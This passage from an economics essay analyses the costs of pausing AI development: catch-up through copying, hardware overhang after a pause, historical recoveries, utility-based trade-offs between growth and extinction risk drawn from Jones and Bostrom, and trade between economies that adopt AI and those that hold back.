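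Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, disagreed in an exchange with Davidson, arguing that spying, leaks and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If AI made research in the leading country a hundred times faster, foreign engineers would still need months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then the product would be obsolete. Leaks would also become rarer, because in a laboratory where AI systems do the work, few people would know the important secrets and a spy would have no staff to join.

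Davidson replied that followers would have AI too. Copiers start with clues, such as a finished product, so AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing from scratch. Kokotajlo had been imagining followers without comparable AI. If progress ran at a hundred times the normal pace, a rival six months behind would be 50 years behind at the normal pace. Davidson conceded that reverse engineering might then be too slow, but thought followers could still catch up if AI software began to improve less rapidly while the build-up of robots and factories still had years to run. Kokotajlo expected that build-up to be too fast for followers to catch up.

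In the Nelson-Phelps equation, they disagree about *c*, the rate of copying. Suppose frontier growth rises a hundredfold, from 1 percent a year to 100 percent. The gap stays at 1.2 if the rate of copying also rises a hundredfold, but grows to 21 if copying stays at 5 percent a year. Davidson's reply works only for followers that use advanced AI themselves. A country that had banned it would copy at human speed, as Kokotajlo describes, even if Davidson is right about everyone else. A country that only refrained from *developing* AI could avoid this by buying access, if the leader was willing to sell.

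AI training methods have already spread between rival countries. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American techniques and improving on them, according to Forethought.

Chips may be easier to hold back, because a follower can learn from taking apart a single chip but needs very large numbers of them to run advanced AI. The United States and its allies already restrict exports of AI chips, and Davidson sees these restrictions as the start of an effort to outgrow authoritarian rivals. Such controls would also have to cover remote access, since a company can rent chips in a foreign data centre without importing any.

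If such controls halved the rate at which a follower copied, the steady gap behind a frontier growing at 10 percent would rise from 3 to 5 in the earlier example. The leader would more likely be willing to sell to a restraining country that was its ally, but that country would need the same chips to catch up, and the leader would decide whether to allow their sale.

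## Whether a temporary pause can be made up later

Suppose an economy would have grown at 18 percent a year with advanced AI, but a pause holds it to 2 percent for five years. Without the pause, its income at the end of those five years would have been 2.2 times as high. Whether the economy later makes up that shortfall depends on how fast it grows after the pause.

| Growth after the pause | Shortfall at restart | 5 years later | 15 years later | 25 years later |
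|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23%, until it has caught up | 2.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.05-fold | none |
| 18% | 2.2-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 15% | 2.2-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.5-fold | 4.7-fold |

(These are continuous rates, as in the formula for a fixed delay.)

To return to its old path after a pause, the economy has to grow faster than it otherwise would have. It can do that only if something useful has built up during the pause, such as unused chips or foreign inventions to copy. If it gets the same growth five years late, as in Latham-Proença's model of delayed adoption, its output runs parallel to the old path and never reaches it.

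The loss keeps increasing if the pause lowers the growth rate for good, for example because engineers emigrated or temporary rules became permanent. It also keeps increasing if growth would have accelerated without limit, because the economy is then five years behind on a curve that keeps getting steeper.

### Catching up after a unilateral pause

A country that paused alone can catch up by copying the leader. If it manages a constant advantage in growth, the time it needs is:

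years to close the gap = length of the pause × growth premium / extra growth afterwards

If a country pauses for five years while the frontier grows 16 percentage points faster, it needs another 16 years to catch up, even if it then grows 5 points faster than the frontier. It has to grow at 23 percent a year for those 16 years, while the frontier grows at 18 percent. Over the full 21 years, it still produces about a fifth less in total than it would have without the pause, because catching up does not bring back the output it missed.

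| Growth premium during a five-year pause | Gap at the end | Years to close it, growing 2 points faster | Years to close it, growing 5 points faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1.2-fold | 7.5 | 3 |
| 8 points | 1.5-fold | 20 | 8 |
| 16 points | 2.2-fold | 40 | 16 |
| 28 points | 4.1-fold | 70 | 28 |

The top row may be the most realistic for the near future. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's capabilities to explode but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 percent more reasonable. At that rate, a country that paused for five years would give up at most about 14 percent of its income, which it could plausibly make up within a decade.

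Catching up looks much harder in the 16-point row. Economists measure the gap in logarithms, so a 2.2-fold gap counts as 0.8. At the usual convergence rate of about 2 percent of the gap a year, the country would gain only 1.6 points of extra growth in the first year, and less as the gap shrank. After 35 years the leader would still be 1.5 times as rich, and its lead would take more than a century to fall to 10 percent. Starting with 5 extra points would require a convergence rate of more than 6 percent a year, which a rich country with good engineers might manage.

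A country that pauses while it is ahead has some time before it falls behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind the leading country in AI capability. About 81 percent of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader's methods spreading to it. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Gan took both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from judgments by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast. The model explains why a pause could last longer than the original lead, but it is not independent evidence that the leader would have a year.

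### What continues during a global pause

If every country pauses, nobody can catch up by copying a rival. Recovery depends on what the world keeps building during the pause.

The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary halt to improving the most advanced models. The government could enforce it by making AI companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The companies would still earn revenue from existing models, and their engineers would keep making those models cheaper to run. Companies might also stockpile training data for the restart.

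Safety research could continue too, but regulators would struggle to separate it from work that makes AI more capable. The group suggests that, under a looser set of limits, companies publish the code and results of anything they count as safety research. A company would then have little reason to disguise capability research as safety work, because its competitors would get the results too.

The group's more ambitious proposal, Plan A, would have the United States and China pause AI software around 2030 but keep building chips and robots. Participating countries would limit growth in robot and chip production to fourfold a year, which still allows a thousandfold increase in five years. The United States alone could have 80 million robots in 2032, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The reviewer expects the robot limit to slow economic growth significantly,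 but growth could still be very fast by historical standards. A pause of this kind could reduce output far less than one that also stopped robots.

### How stored-up hardware could speed up the restart

If companies keep adding chips while they are not allowed to train better models, they will have far more computing power when the pause ends than when it began. AI researchers call this a hardware overhang. The extra computing power would help AI development make up some of the lost time.

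Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a formula for how much. It covers a takeoff, here the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts at practically all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months. Gan assumes that computing power quadruples every year and that research speed rises with its square root, so research capacity doubles every year. If a pause of *p* years comes at the very start, the takeoff ends *T* years after that start, where:

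2^T = 2^1.5 + 2^p − 1

| Length of pause | Takeoff after the restart | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | none |
| 1 year | 11 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 22 months |
| 5 years | 1 month | 43 months |

A one-year pause delays the end of the takeoff by only five months, because the chips added during the pause shorten the takeoff by seven months. They can never save more than 18 months, which is how long the takeoff would have lasted without a pause. Most of a five-year pause therefore cannot be made up, even though the takeoff that follows lasts only about a month. If computing power stayed constant during the pause and then grew as before, the takeoff would still last 18 months and the delay would equal the full length of the pause.

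Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises the same concern about an agreement that collapses. Under Plan A, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster, while Gan's square root implies about three times. If the agreement broke down in 2033, progress that would have taken a year could take two weeks, and in 2040 it could take less than a day. Developers would also have a stock of new software methods that the agreement had kept them from using.

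The chips that would help the economy make up for lost time after a pause would also make the restart more dangerous. Forethought leans towards halting the construction of chip factories and data centres while letting software improve slowly. This would make the restart less sudden, but it would also leave less computing power for the recovery. It could also make AI harder to check, since large models that reason in readable text may be easier to check than smaller, more efficient ones that do not.

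### Would the hardware really build up?

A hardware overhang requires companies to keep buying chips that they cannot use to train better models. Some popular estimates omit this. In a comment on *Against argument from overhang risk*, a 2024 forum post, one reader calculated that after a three-year pause a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power. If hardware prices halve every two and a half years, the pace that Erdil and Besiroglu reported, the same money would buy only 2.3 times as much. For a large overhang to build up, companies would also have to invest heavily throughout the pause. They might do so if demand for existing models kept growing, but they would have lost one of their main reasons to buy chips.

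Investment that stopped would also take years to restart. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the time needed to significantly upgrade a chip factory at about two years. Meta's Hyperion data centre, which will need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, takes four to five years. If investors cancelled such projects at the start of a pause, the later takeoff would be slower, and the economy would be less able to make up what it had missed.

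A pause on computing power could slow software as well. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. In their model, better algorithms come from experiments that need chips, so halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of task length. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, which slow after 2028, they find that AI would manage month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. If their model is right, fewer new methods would be available at the end of a pause that also covered chips.

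The model assumes that a shortage of chips, never of researchers, limits research, so it rules out AI systems that improve software without more hardware. The accompanying test covers only two families of AI models. The paper also treats task length as growing steadily, doubling about every seven months since 2019, but a later estimate that Latham-Proença cites puts the doubling time since 2023 at closer to four months.

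AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for the same pattern elsewhere and found none. That makes a sudden leap after a pause less likely, but few other technologies have halted while their most important input kept multiplying every year.

### Countries that caught up

The Second World War left Japan's cities in ruins, and in 1950 Japan's income per head was about a fifth of America's. By 1973 it was about two thirds, well above the prewar ratio. Over those 23 years Japan grew some 5 percentage points a year faster than the United States, the same advantage as in the 16-year recovery above. West Germany grew roughly 2.5 points a year faster than the United States over the same period, and its income per head rose from about two fifths of the American level to about seven tenths.

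Like a rich country after an AI pause, postwar Japan and West Germany still had most of their engineers, managers and schools. But much of their early growth came from replacing the equipment and materials that skilled people had lost. A country that paused AI would still have its old factories and would need to build new kinds, with workers who had little practice in using them. Japan and West Germany could also buy American technology and sell to American customers, which a leader in AI might not allow. And the frontier they were chasing grew by only about 2.5 percent a year per head, so Japan needed to grow at about 8 percent a year rather than 23 percent.

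South Korea's income per head rose from about a tenth of the American level in 1960 to about half in 2000, which means it grew almost 4 percentage points a year faster for four decades. This shows that the disadvantage of a late start need not be permanent. But South Korea began as a poor country with few modern industries, so it is a better comparison for a developing country that gets AI late than for a rich one that chose to wait.

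China is the closest example of a country whose government restrained its economy and then changed its mind. Until the late 1970s its leaders kept out most foreign trade, investment and technology, though for reasons that had little to do with safety. After they reversed this policy, China began four decades of catch-up growth. The economist Diane Coyle compares this growth to the extreme AI scenario of 15.4 percent in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), but China averaged only 9.5 percent. Its income per head is still well below half the American level. China started much further behind than a rich country would be after a five-year pause, so it had more to copy and far more to build.

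These are all famous successes, and a fair sample would also include the many countries that fell behind and stayed behind. No country has grown at close to 23 percent for 16 years.

### Crises that left lasting losses

The evidence from recessions is less encouraging. In a sample of 190 rich and poor countries, Cerra and Saxena (2008) found in *Growth Dynamics* that the output lost in financial crises and some political crises was highly persistent. Output partly rebounded after civil wars, but not significantly after financial crises. Growth usually resumed, but along a lower path. The lasting loss averaged about 5 percent of output after a balance of payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, and about 10 percent after a banking crisis.

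*The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018) used data from 1974 to 2012 to extend the finding to recessions of every type, including those that followed foreign shocks or small policy mistakes. This matters for AI because it suggests that economies do not automatically return to their old trend once the original problem is gone.

Unlike a banking crisis, a planned pause need not bankrupt sound firms or leave people unemployed for years. A government could announce the end date in advance, and firms could prepare for it. Economic forecasts also tended to be too optimistic before financial crises, so some of the output counted as lost may never have been attainable. But a pause that caused a financial crash could do the same kind of lasting damage, in addition to delaying growth.

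Permanently losing 10 percent of output would be a disaster by normal standards, but forgoing a 16-point growth premium for five years leaves income 55 percent lower than it would have been.

### Why the answer depends on where growth ends

Suppose AI raises income per head from $50,000 to $500,000 and growth then stops. A five-year pause moves the whole climb five years later. People have less during those years, but they reach the same final income, so the delay costs time and nothing else. The total is easy to calculate:

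total income lost = length of delay × (final yearly income − starting yearly income)

Here the total loss is $2.25 million per person over the entire transition. The total is the same whether the transition takes ten years or fifty, because a slower transition means smaller yearly losses over more years.

Gan's model of AI services has a similar end point, because capability stops rising when the takeoff ends. One policy in the model delays every stage of development by a year and puts a great deal of computing power into safety research, and customers get no AI services for the first 30 months. They lose the entire value of those services over the first two years but only 13 percent of it over five years. From month 30 they get the same services they would have had without the delay, so the percentage lost keeps falling as the period measured gets longer.

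If growth instead settles at a constant 18 percent, the 2.2-fold shortfall is permanent unless a period of faster growth closes it. A government therefore cannot estimate the long-run cost of a pause without assuming where growth ends, which nobody knows. A very high ceiling might take generations to reach, so for people alive now a temporary loss may differ little from a permanent one.

### Forecasts of a pause's financial effects

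In May 2026, McCluskey published one of the few attempts to put numbers on a pause. In that scenario, an international agency drastically restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028, slowing progress to a fifth of its normal speed. Existing systems stay in use and robots keep improving at almost the same pace. McCluskey's central forecast for American share prices is:

| | Immediate change | After one year |
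|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, an index of large US companies | −28% | −18% |
| Leading AI laboratories | −69% | −64% |
| Chip companies | −56% | −50% |
| Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | −34% | −24% |
| Companies in the index outside AI | −12% | −1% |

Interest rates in 2029 would be about 7 percent, compared with 11 percent without restrictions, because companies would compete less for money to invest.

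The length of the pause makes little difference to the immediate fall in the S&P 500, which is 27.5 percent for a one-year pause and 29.6 percent for a four-year one. The strictness of regulation afterwards matters more. McCluskey assumes that AI will improve at half its unrestricted speed after the pause. As a result, the revenue of the fast-growing AI businesses in the model is 2.3 times lower in 2030 than it would be without a pause, and 7.7 times lower in 2040. The loss keeps growing because the rules are never fully lifted.

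McCluskey calls some of these assumptions fairly arbitrary, including that economic growth would otherwise reach 30 percent by 2040. Share prices are also a poor measure of output, since they reflect the profits investors expect many years ahead. A crash would make shareholders poorer immediately, even if factories and offices produced as much as before.

The closest mainstream estimate is of the effects of a fall in AI investment, not a ban on better models. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that the consultancy expects such a fall to slow US growth without causing a recession, if demand for AI services holds up. Economies that supply the equipment, such as Taiwan and South Korea, would be more exposed.

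Direct estimates of the lost output are even rarer. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) asked how much growth the world would lose if companies stopped training new frontier models but could still adapt existing ones, build better software around them and reorganize their work. Guthmann had not seen a good analysis of this. Answering the question would require knowing how much more the economy can get out of existing models, and McCluskey and Barnett disagreed about that even for robots.

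## What a year of delay costs people, and how it is weighed against risk

An extra $10,000 a year greatly improves the life of someone who earns $10,000 but makes little difference to someone who earns a million. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, where utility measures how well off a person is. An income ten times as high is therefore less than ten times as good, and the income lost to a pause overstates the harm if the people who lose it would have been very rich.

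### How much a higher income is worth

Economists often assume that utility rises with the logarithm of income. Every doubling of income then adds the same amount of utility, so going from $500,000 to $1 million is worth as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000. Another common assumption is that utility approaches a ceiling as income grows.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) compares income and survival on the same scale, starting from how much Americans will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Typical estimates value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each remaining year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

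In units where a year of life today is worth 6 and a 1 percent rise in today's income adds 0.01, the two assumptions give:

| Income (today = 1) | Logarithmic: 6 + ln(income) | With a ceiling: 7 − 1/income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 6.99 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7.0 |

A tenfold income makes a year of life 38 percent better on the logarithmic assumption and 15 percent better with the ceiling.

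### A break-even for one year of delay

Suppose the whole world delays advanced AI by a year and never makes up the lost growth. The logarithm of income is then lower by the growth premium *g* in every later year, so with logarithmic utility each person loses *g* units a year. Extinction would cost each person 6 units a year. The delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than:

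g / 6

With a premium of 16 percentage points, the delay is justified if it cuts the risk by at least 0.16 / 6, or about 2.7 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 10 percent to 7 percent would be enough, but cutting it to 8 percent would not. With a premium of one point, a cut of about 0.17 points is enough.

This illustration depends on several assumptions. It treats the lost growth as permanent, but whether it is depends on what happens after the pause. It applies an average American's valuation of life to everyone, and ignores deaths during the year that better medicine would have prevented. It also values all later years at today's income. If AI makes people richer, they would lose more from extinction, so a smaller cut in risk would justify the pause.

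The table below corrects for rising income, assuming that income grows 2 percent a year without AI and 2 percent plus the premium with it. It also discounts later years by 2 percent a year, half for impatience and half for the chance of dying.

| Growth premium | Simple rule, g / 6 | Logarithmic utility, rising income | Utility ceiling, rising income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
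| 16 points | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.23 |
| 28 points | 4.7 | 1.3 | 0.25 |

(The last three columns give the cut in extinction risk, in percentage points, that justifies a year's delay.)

The simple rule fails if utility has a ceiling. Raising the premium from 16 to 28 points hardly changes the answer, because the delay's permanent effect on income soon falls on people so rich that more income adds little to their utility. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, waiting a year would only mean one more year at a utility of 6 instead of 7. Explosive growth can therefore create an enormous income gap without making a year's delay much more harmful to the people who wait.

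For someone with half the average American's consumption, the ceiling formula makes a year of life worth only 2.5 years of consumption. At today's incomes, a 16-point delay would have to cut the risk by 6.4 points to be justified for that person. Jones likewise expects poor people to be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI, since the poor have more to gain from higher consumption.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

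Jones's own model addresses the same trade-off by calculating how much extinction risk society should accept in return for growth. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and society can stop using it at any time. Continuing to use AI is worthwhile as long as the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life is below the growth rate.

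At a risk of 2 percent a year, society should never start, because the expected loss, 0.02 × 6 = 0.12, exceeds the gain of 0.10. At 1 percent, it should start and continue until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With logarithmic utility, this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the chance of extinction is one in three. With the ceiling, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. Jones made up the risks of 1 and 2 percent to show how sensitive the answer is to them.

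In a richer version, society either forgoes AI and keeps growing at 2 percent a year, or adopts it and faces a one-time risk of extinction. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking. The parameter γ (gamma) sets how quickly utility levels off. Utility is logarithmic at γ = 1, has the ceiling used above at γ = 2, and levels off faster still at γ = 3.

| What AI brings if it succeeds | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
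|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk far more than infinite consumption does. Without AI, a person's expected discounted utility over all future years is 325 units. Infinite consumption would raise it only to 350, since 2 percent growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on utility anyway. Halving the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 adds years of life, and the ceiling does not reduce their value. Together with infinite consumption, it raises the total to 467. Trading 325 for a chance at 467 is worthwhile if the risk is below 30 percent.

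The halved death rate is a bold assumption, since it doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of people, but acknowledges that many would consider the first much worse.

The ceiling also matters in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which assumes that extinction risk rises as AI makes people richer. The paper finds very little tolerance for this risk when γ is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth. When γ is 1 or below, tolerance is much higher and rises with the growth rate.

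Jones's cutoffs compare using AI now with never using it, so they are little help in judging a pause. Jones notes that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extended the model to cover pauses. After Houlden corrected a coding error in August 2025, the results included cases where some pause was best.

### Counting only people alive today

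If the main benefit of AI is longer life, the main harm of delay is that people die waiting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of advanced AI, uses these deaths to argue for moving quickly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if the only aim is to benefit those now alive. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

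People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch raises life expectancy as long as:

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

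The more useful versions of the model allow waiting. Safety research lowers the risk by a constant percentage each year, while people continue to die of other causes. The best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
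| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Slow safety progress can shorten the best delay because each year of waiting reduces the risk so little. Giving less weight to distant years usually lengthens the delay, because most of the benefit of a 1,400-year life lies far in the future. A 3 percent discount rate raises the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years when the risk starts at 20 percent and falls each year by a tenth of its current level, reaching 18 percent after the first year.

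At a risk of 20 percent, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. That threshold is probably too high for short delays, because the model gives everyone a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life. In reality most people die old, and Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. At that death rate, a cut of about half a percentage point would justify a one-year delay.

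Bostrom's practical advice comes from a version of his model in which safety work speeds up once researchers have a finished system, because they can test it in confinement and use its abilities to help them. He assumes that risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, then 25 percent for a year, and more slowly after that.

Suppose the technology is five years away, the starting risk is 20 percent and safety work lowers it by 5 percent a year until then. In Bostrom's model, the best policy is to pause for about nine months once the system exists. If society could also speed up development, the best policy would be to skip the five years entirely and pause for 16 months before full deployment.

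The advice depends heavily on the burst of safety progress. Bostrom gives plausible reasons for expecting one, but the rates are assumed rather than measured. If researchers learned little more from the finished system than from its predecessors, there would be much less reason to build it quickly.

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and more exotic matters such as the moral status of digital minds. He also says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a real pause could backfire. For example, it could push development into military programmes or less careful countries, or let hardware build up and make the restart more dangerous.

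### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects strongly to this approach. He argues that most people's preferences are very different from those in the model. In his view, they care about what happens after their deaths, and few would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also criticizes the paper that presents the model for never mentioning consent, and thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

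Bostrom states that the paper considers only existing people, and Häggström calls this statement a "deniability clause". It lets Bostrom disown the paper's conclusion as a mere calculation, but policymakers may still read the conclusion as a recommendation to hurry.

Critics on LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, raised related objections. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Another pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk of extinction to mean the expected share of people who die. On that reading, killing 97 percent of humanity so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years would be acceptable under the formula. Few people would accept this, even though everyone would have the same life expectancy as in the original gamble if the survivors were chosen at random.

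In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that counting only existing people is not the view he would endorse overall. He said it may still be part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is a normal method in philosophy. He added that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. On consent, he replied that patients who decide for themselves about surgery can still benefit from an analysis of the odds. He also conceded that people might well quote the paper without its caveats.

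These replies justify doing the calculation, but they don't make its cutoffs a good guide to policy. A government that serves its current citizens must also consider their wish for their grandchildren, and humanity, to survive. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out because young people also want their parents to live, but that argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

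Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments would make a longer wait for superintelligence attractive, since fewer people would die in the meantime. His model's main results assume that no such treatments arrive before the launch.

### Counting future generations

If everyone who could ever live counts equally, a short delay loses only a tiny share of all potential lives. Even so, the number lost is large. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the local supercluster of galaxies could support about 10^23 people at a time, so each second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

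Even so, a delay of a few years would waste only a tiny fraction of what is possible, because galaxies last for billions of years, while extinction would waste all of it. Bostrom calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that calculation, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point, whereas the simple rule requires a cut of 2.7 points.

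Bostrom's two papers are consistent. *Astronomical Waste* already argued that someone who cares mainly about existing people should emphasize speed more, because those people have to live long enough to benefit.

Jones finds an apparent exception when AI halves the death rate. Giving more weight to the future then raises the acceptable risk to about 90 percent, because every later generation also lives longer. But this again assumes that a society that declines AI now will never gain those longer lives. If it only waits, later generations will still live longer, so the argument for accepting such a high risk disappears.

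A pause can also be the wrong choice on the view that counts future generations. *Astronomical Waste* defines an existential risk to include anything that would permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential, and in a later paper Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. If humanity needs advanced AI to reach its potential, a pause that cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points but had a 3 percent chance of ending advanced AI for good would do more harm than good. On this view, a pause's length matters far less than whether it makes AI safer and whether it ends.

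## What a non-adopting economy gains from trade with automated ones

A country that declines advanced AI can still buy what other countries make with it. If automation abroad makes cars and medicines much cheaper, people at home can afford more of them without changing how they work. The country could therefore get richer through trade even as it falls further behind automated economies. The size of the gain depends mostly on whether its exports keep their value.

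### Why both sides gain

An economy whose machines are better at everything can still have reason to buy from others, because making more of one good at home means making less of another. A country has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner does.

Suppose an adopting economy has 100 workers and a restraining economy has 1,000. In a day, one worker can make:

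| | Medicines | or shirts |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting economy | 20 | 5 |
| Restraining economy | 0.5 | 2 |

The adopter is 40 times as productive as the non-adopting economy at making medicines and 2.5 times as productive at making shirts. But it gives up four medicines for each shirt it makes, while the non-adopting economy gives up only a quarter of a medicine.

Suppose people in both economies spend half their income on each good. Without trade, each person in the adopting economy gets 10 medicines and 2.5 shirts, and each person in the restraining economy gets 0.25 medicines and 1 shirt. With trade, the adopting economy makes only medicines, the restraining economy makes only shirts, and they trade one medicine for one shirt. Each person in the adopting economy then gets 10 of each good, and each person in the restraining economy gets 1 of each. Everyone has four times as much of the imported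 good and the same amount of the other.

When people split their spending evenly between medicines and shirts, the square root of the product of the two quantities consumed measures real income. Trade doubles it in both countries, from 5 to 10 in the adopter and from 0.5 to 1 in the non-adopter, so the adopter is still ten times as rich.

The numbers come from Paul Samuelson's *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (2004). They are multiplied by ten here, and the goods are given names. Samuelson adds that the poorer country would gain more per person if it were smaller, because its exports would be scarcer. With 500 workers instead of 1,000, it would get two medicines for each shirt.

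### Growth from cheaper imports

If imports keep getting cheaper, a country's real income keeps growing:

growth in real income = share of spending on imports × yearly fall in their relative price

Suppose 30 percent of spending goes to imports whose price falls by 20 percent a year relative to home output. The log price falls by 0.223 a year, so real income grows by 0.30 × 0.223, or about 6.7 percent a year, without any domestic automation. That is faster than almost any rich country grows today. If only 10 percent of spending went to such imports, growth would be 2.2 percent.

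The income gap can still widen while people in the restraining economy become richer than ever. If the adopting economy's income grows by 18 percent a year, compounded continuously, it reaches 6 times its starting level after ten years. If the restraining economy's income nearly doubles over the same period, the ratio between the two incomes grows about threefold.

The calculation assumes that spending shares stay fixed, so people buy proportionally more of the imports as prices fall. If they kept buying the same quantities, the total gain could never exceed 43 percent, because everything else, initially 70 percent of their spending, would cost as much as before (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43). This is the weak-links problem again, since cheap imports such as televisions are poor substitutes for services such as nursing.

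It also assumes that the country's exports keep their value relative to the rest of its output. That assumption is much less safe.

### When automated economies make the same exports

In Samuelson's model, the effect on the restraining economy depends on which good the adopter gets better at making. Starting from trade in medicines and shirts, the results are:

| Rise in the adopter's productivity | Adopter's income per person | Restraining economy's income per person | Gap ratio |
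|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 4-fold in medicines | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| 10-fold in both goods | 50 | 2 | 25 |
| 8-fold in shirts | 14 | 0.7 | 20 |
| 16-fold in shirts | 20 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 64-fold in shirts | 40 | 1 | 40 |

Progress in making medicines, the adopter's own export, makes both countries richer, as in the import-price example. Progress in making shirts has no effect until the adopter's productivity has more than quadrupled, because until then it does better by buying them. After that, the adopter starts making its own shirts, and their price falls. Once its productivity has risen 16-fold, making a shirt means giving up a quarter of a medicine in both countries, so they have no reason to trade. The restraining economy's income then falls to its level without trade, which is half of what it had been.

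In Samuelson's original example, the poorer country (China) makes the advance and the richer one (the United States) loses, but the arithmetic is the same if the roles are reversed. Trade in this model cannot leave a country poorer than it would be without trade. However, a trading partner's advance can still make a country poorer than it was before by reducing its gains from trade, which may be large after decades of trading.

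The row for progress in both goods is the most relevant to full automation, which would make nearly everything cheaper to produce. The restraining economy's income rises to 2 and stays there, even if the adopter becomes a thousand times as productive. Once the adopter makes some shirts itself, a shirt trades for the four medicines the adopter gives up to make one, and further progress in both goods leaves that price unchanged. Growth of 6.7 percent a year from cheap imports therefore requires the adopting economies to keep improving much faster at making what they sell than at making what they buy.

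A loss from competition can also reverse. At 64-fold progress in shirts, the restraining economy's income is back to its old level of 1 because it has switched to making medicines and buys extremely cheap shirts. Cheng and Zhang (2017), in *Can productivity progress in China hurt the US?*, reach a similar conclusion with three goods: one country's progress can hurt another, but the loss is less permanent than Samuelson's example suggests. If the adopter's productivity in shirts rose by 30 percent a year, the restraining economy's income would be below its old level for about ten and a half years. This estimate assumes that its shirtmakers can learn to make medicines, but in practice many could not.

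In Samuelson's three-good version, both countries make the third good from the start. When one doubles its productivity in that good, the other stops making it and permanently loses 20.6 percent of its income. A rich country that held back AI would probably be in this position, because it would sell the kinds of cars, machinery and chemicals that automated economies already make for themselves, while a country that exports coffee would be less exposed.

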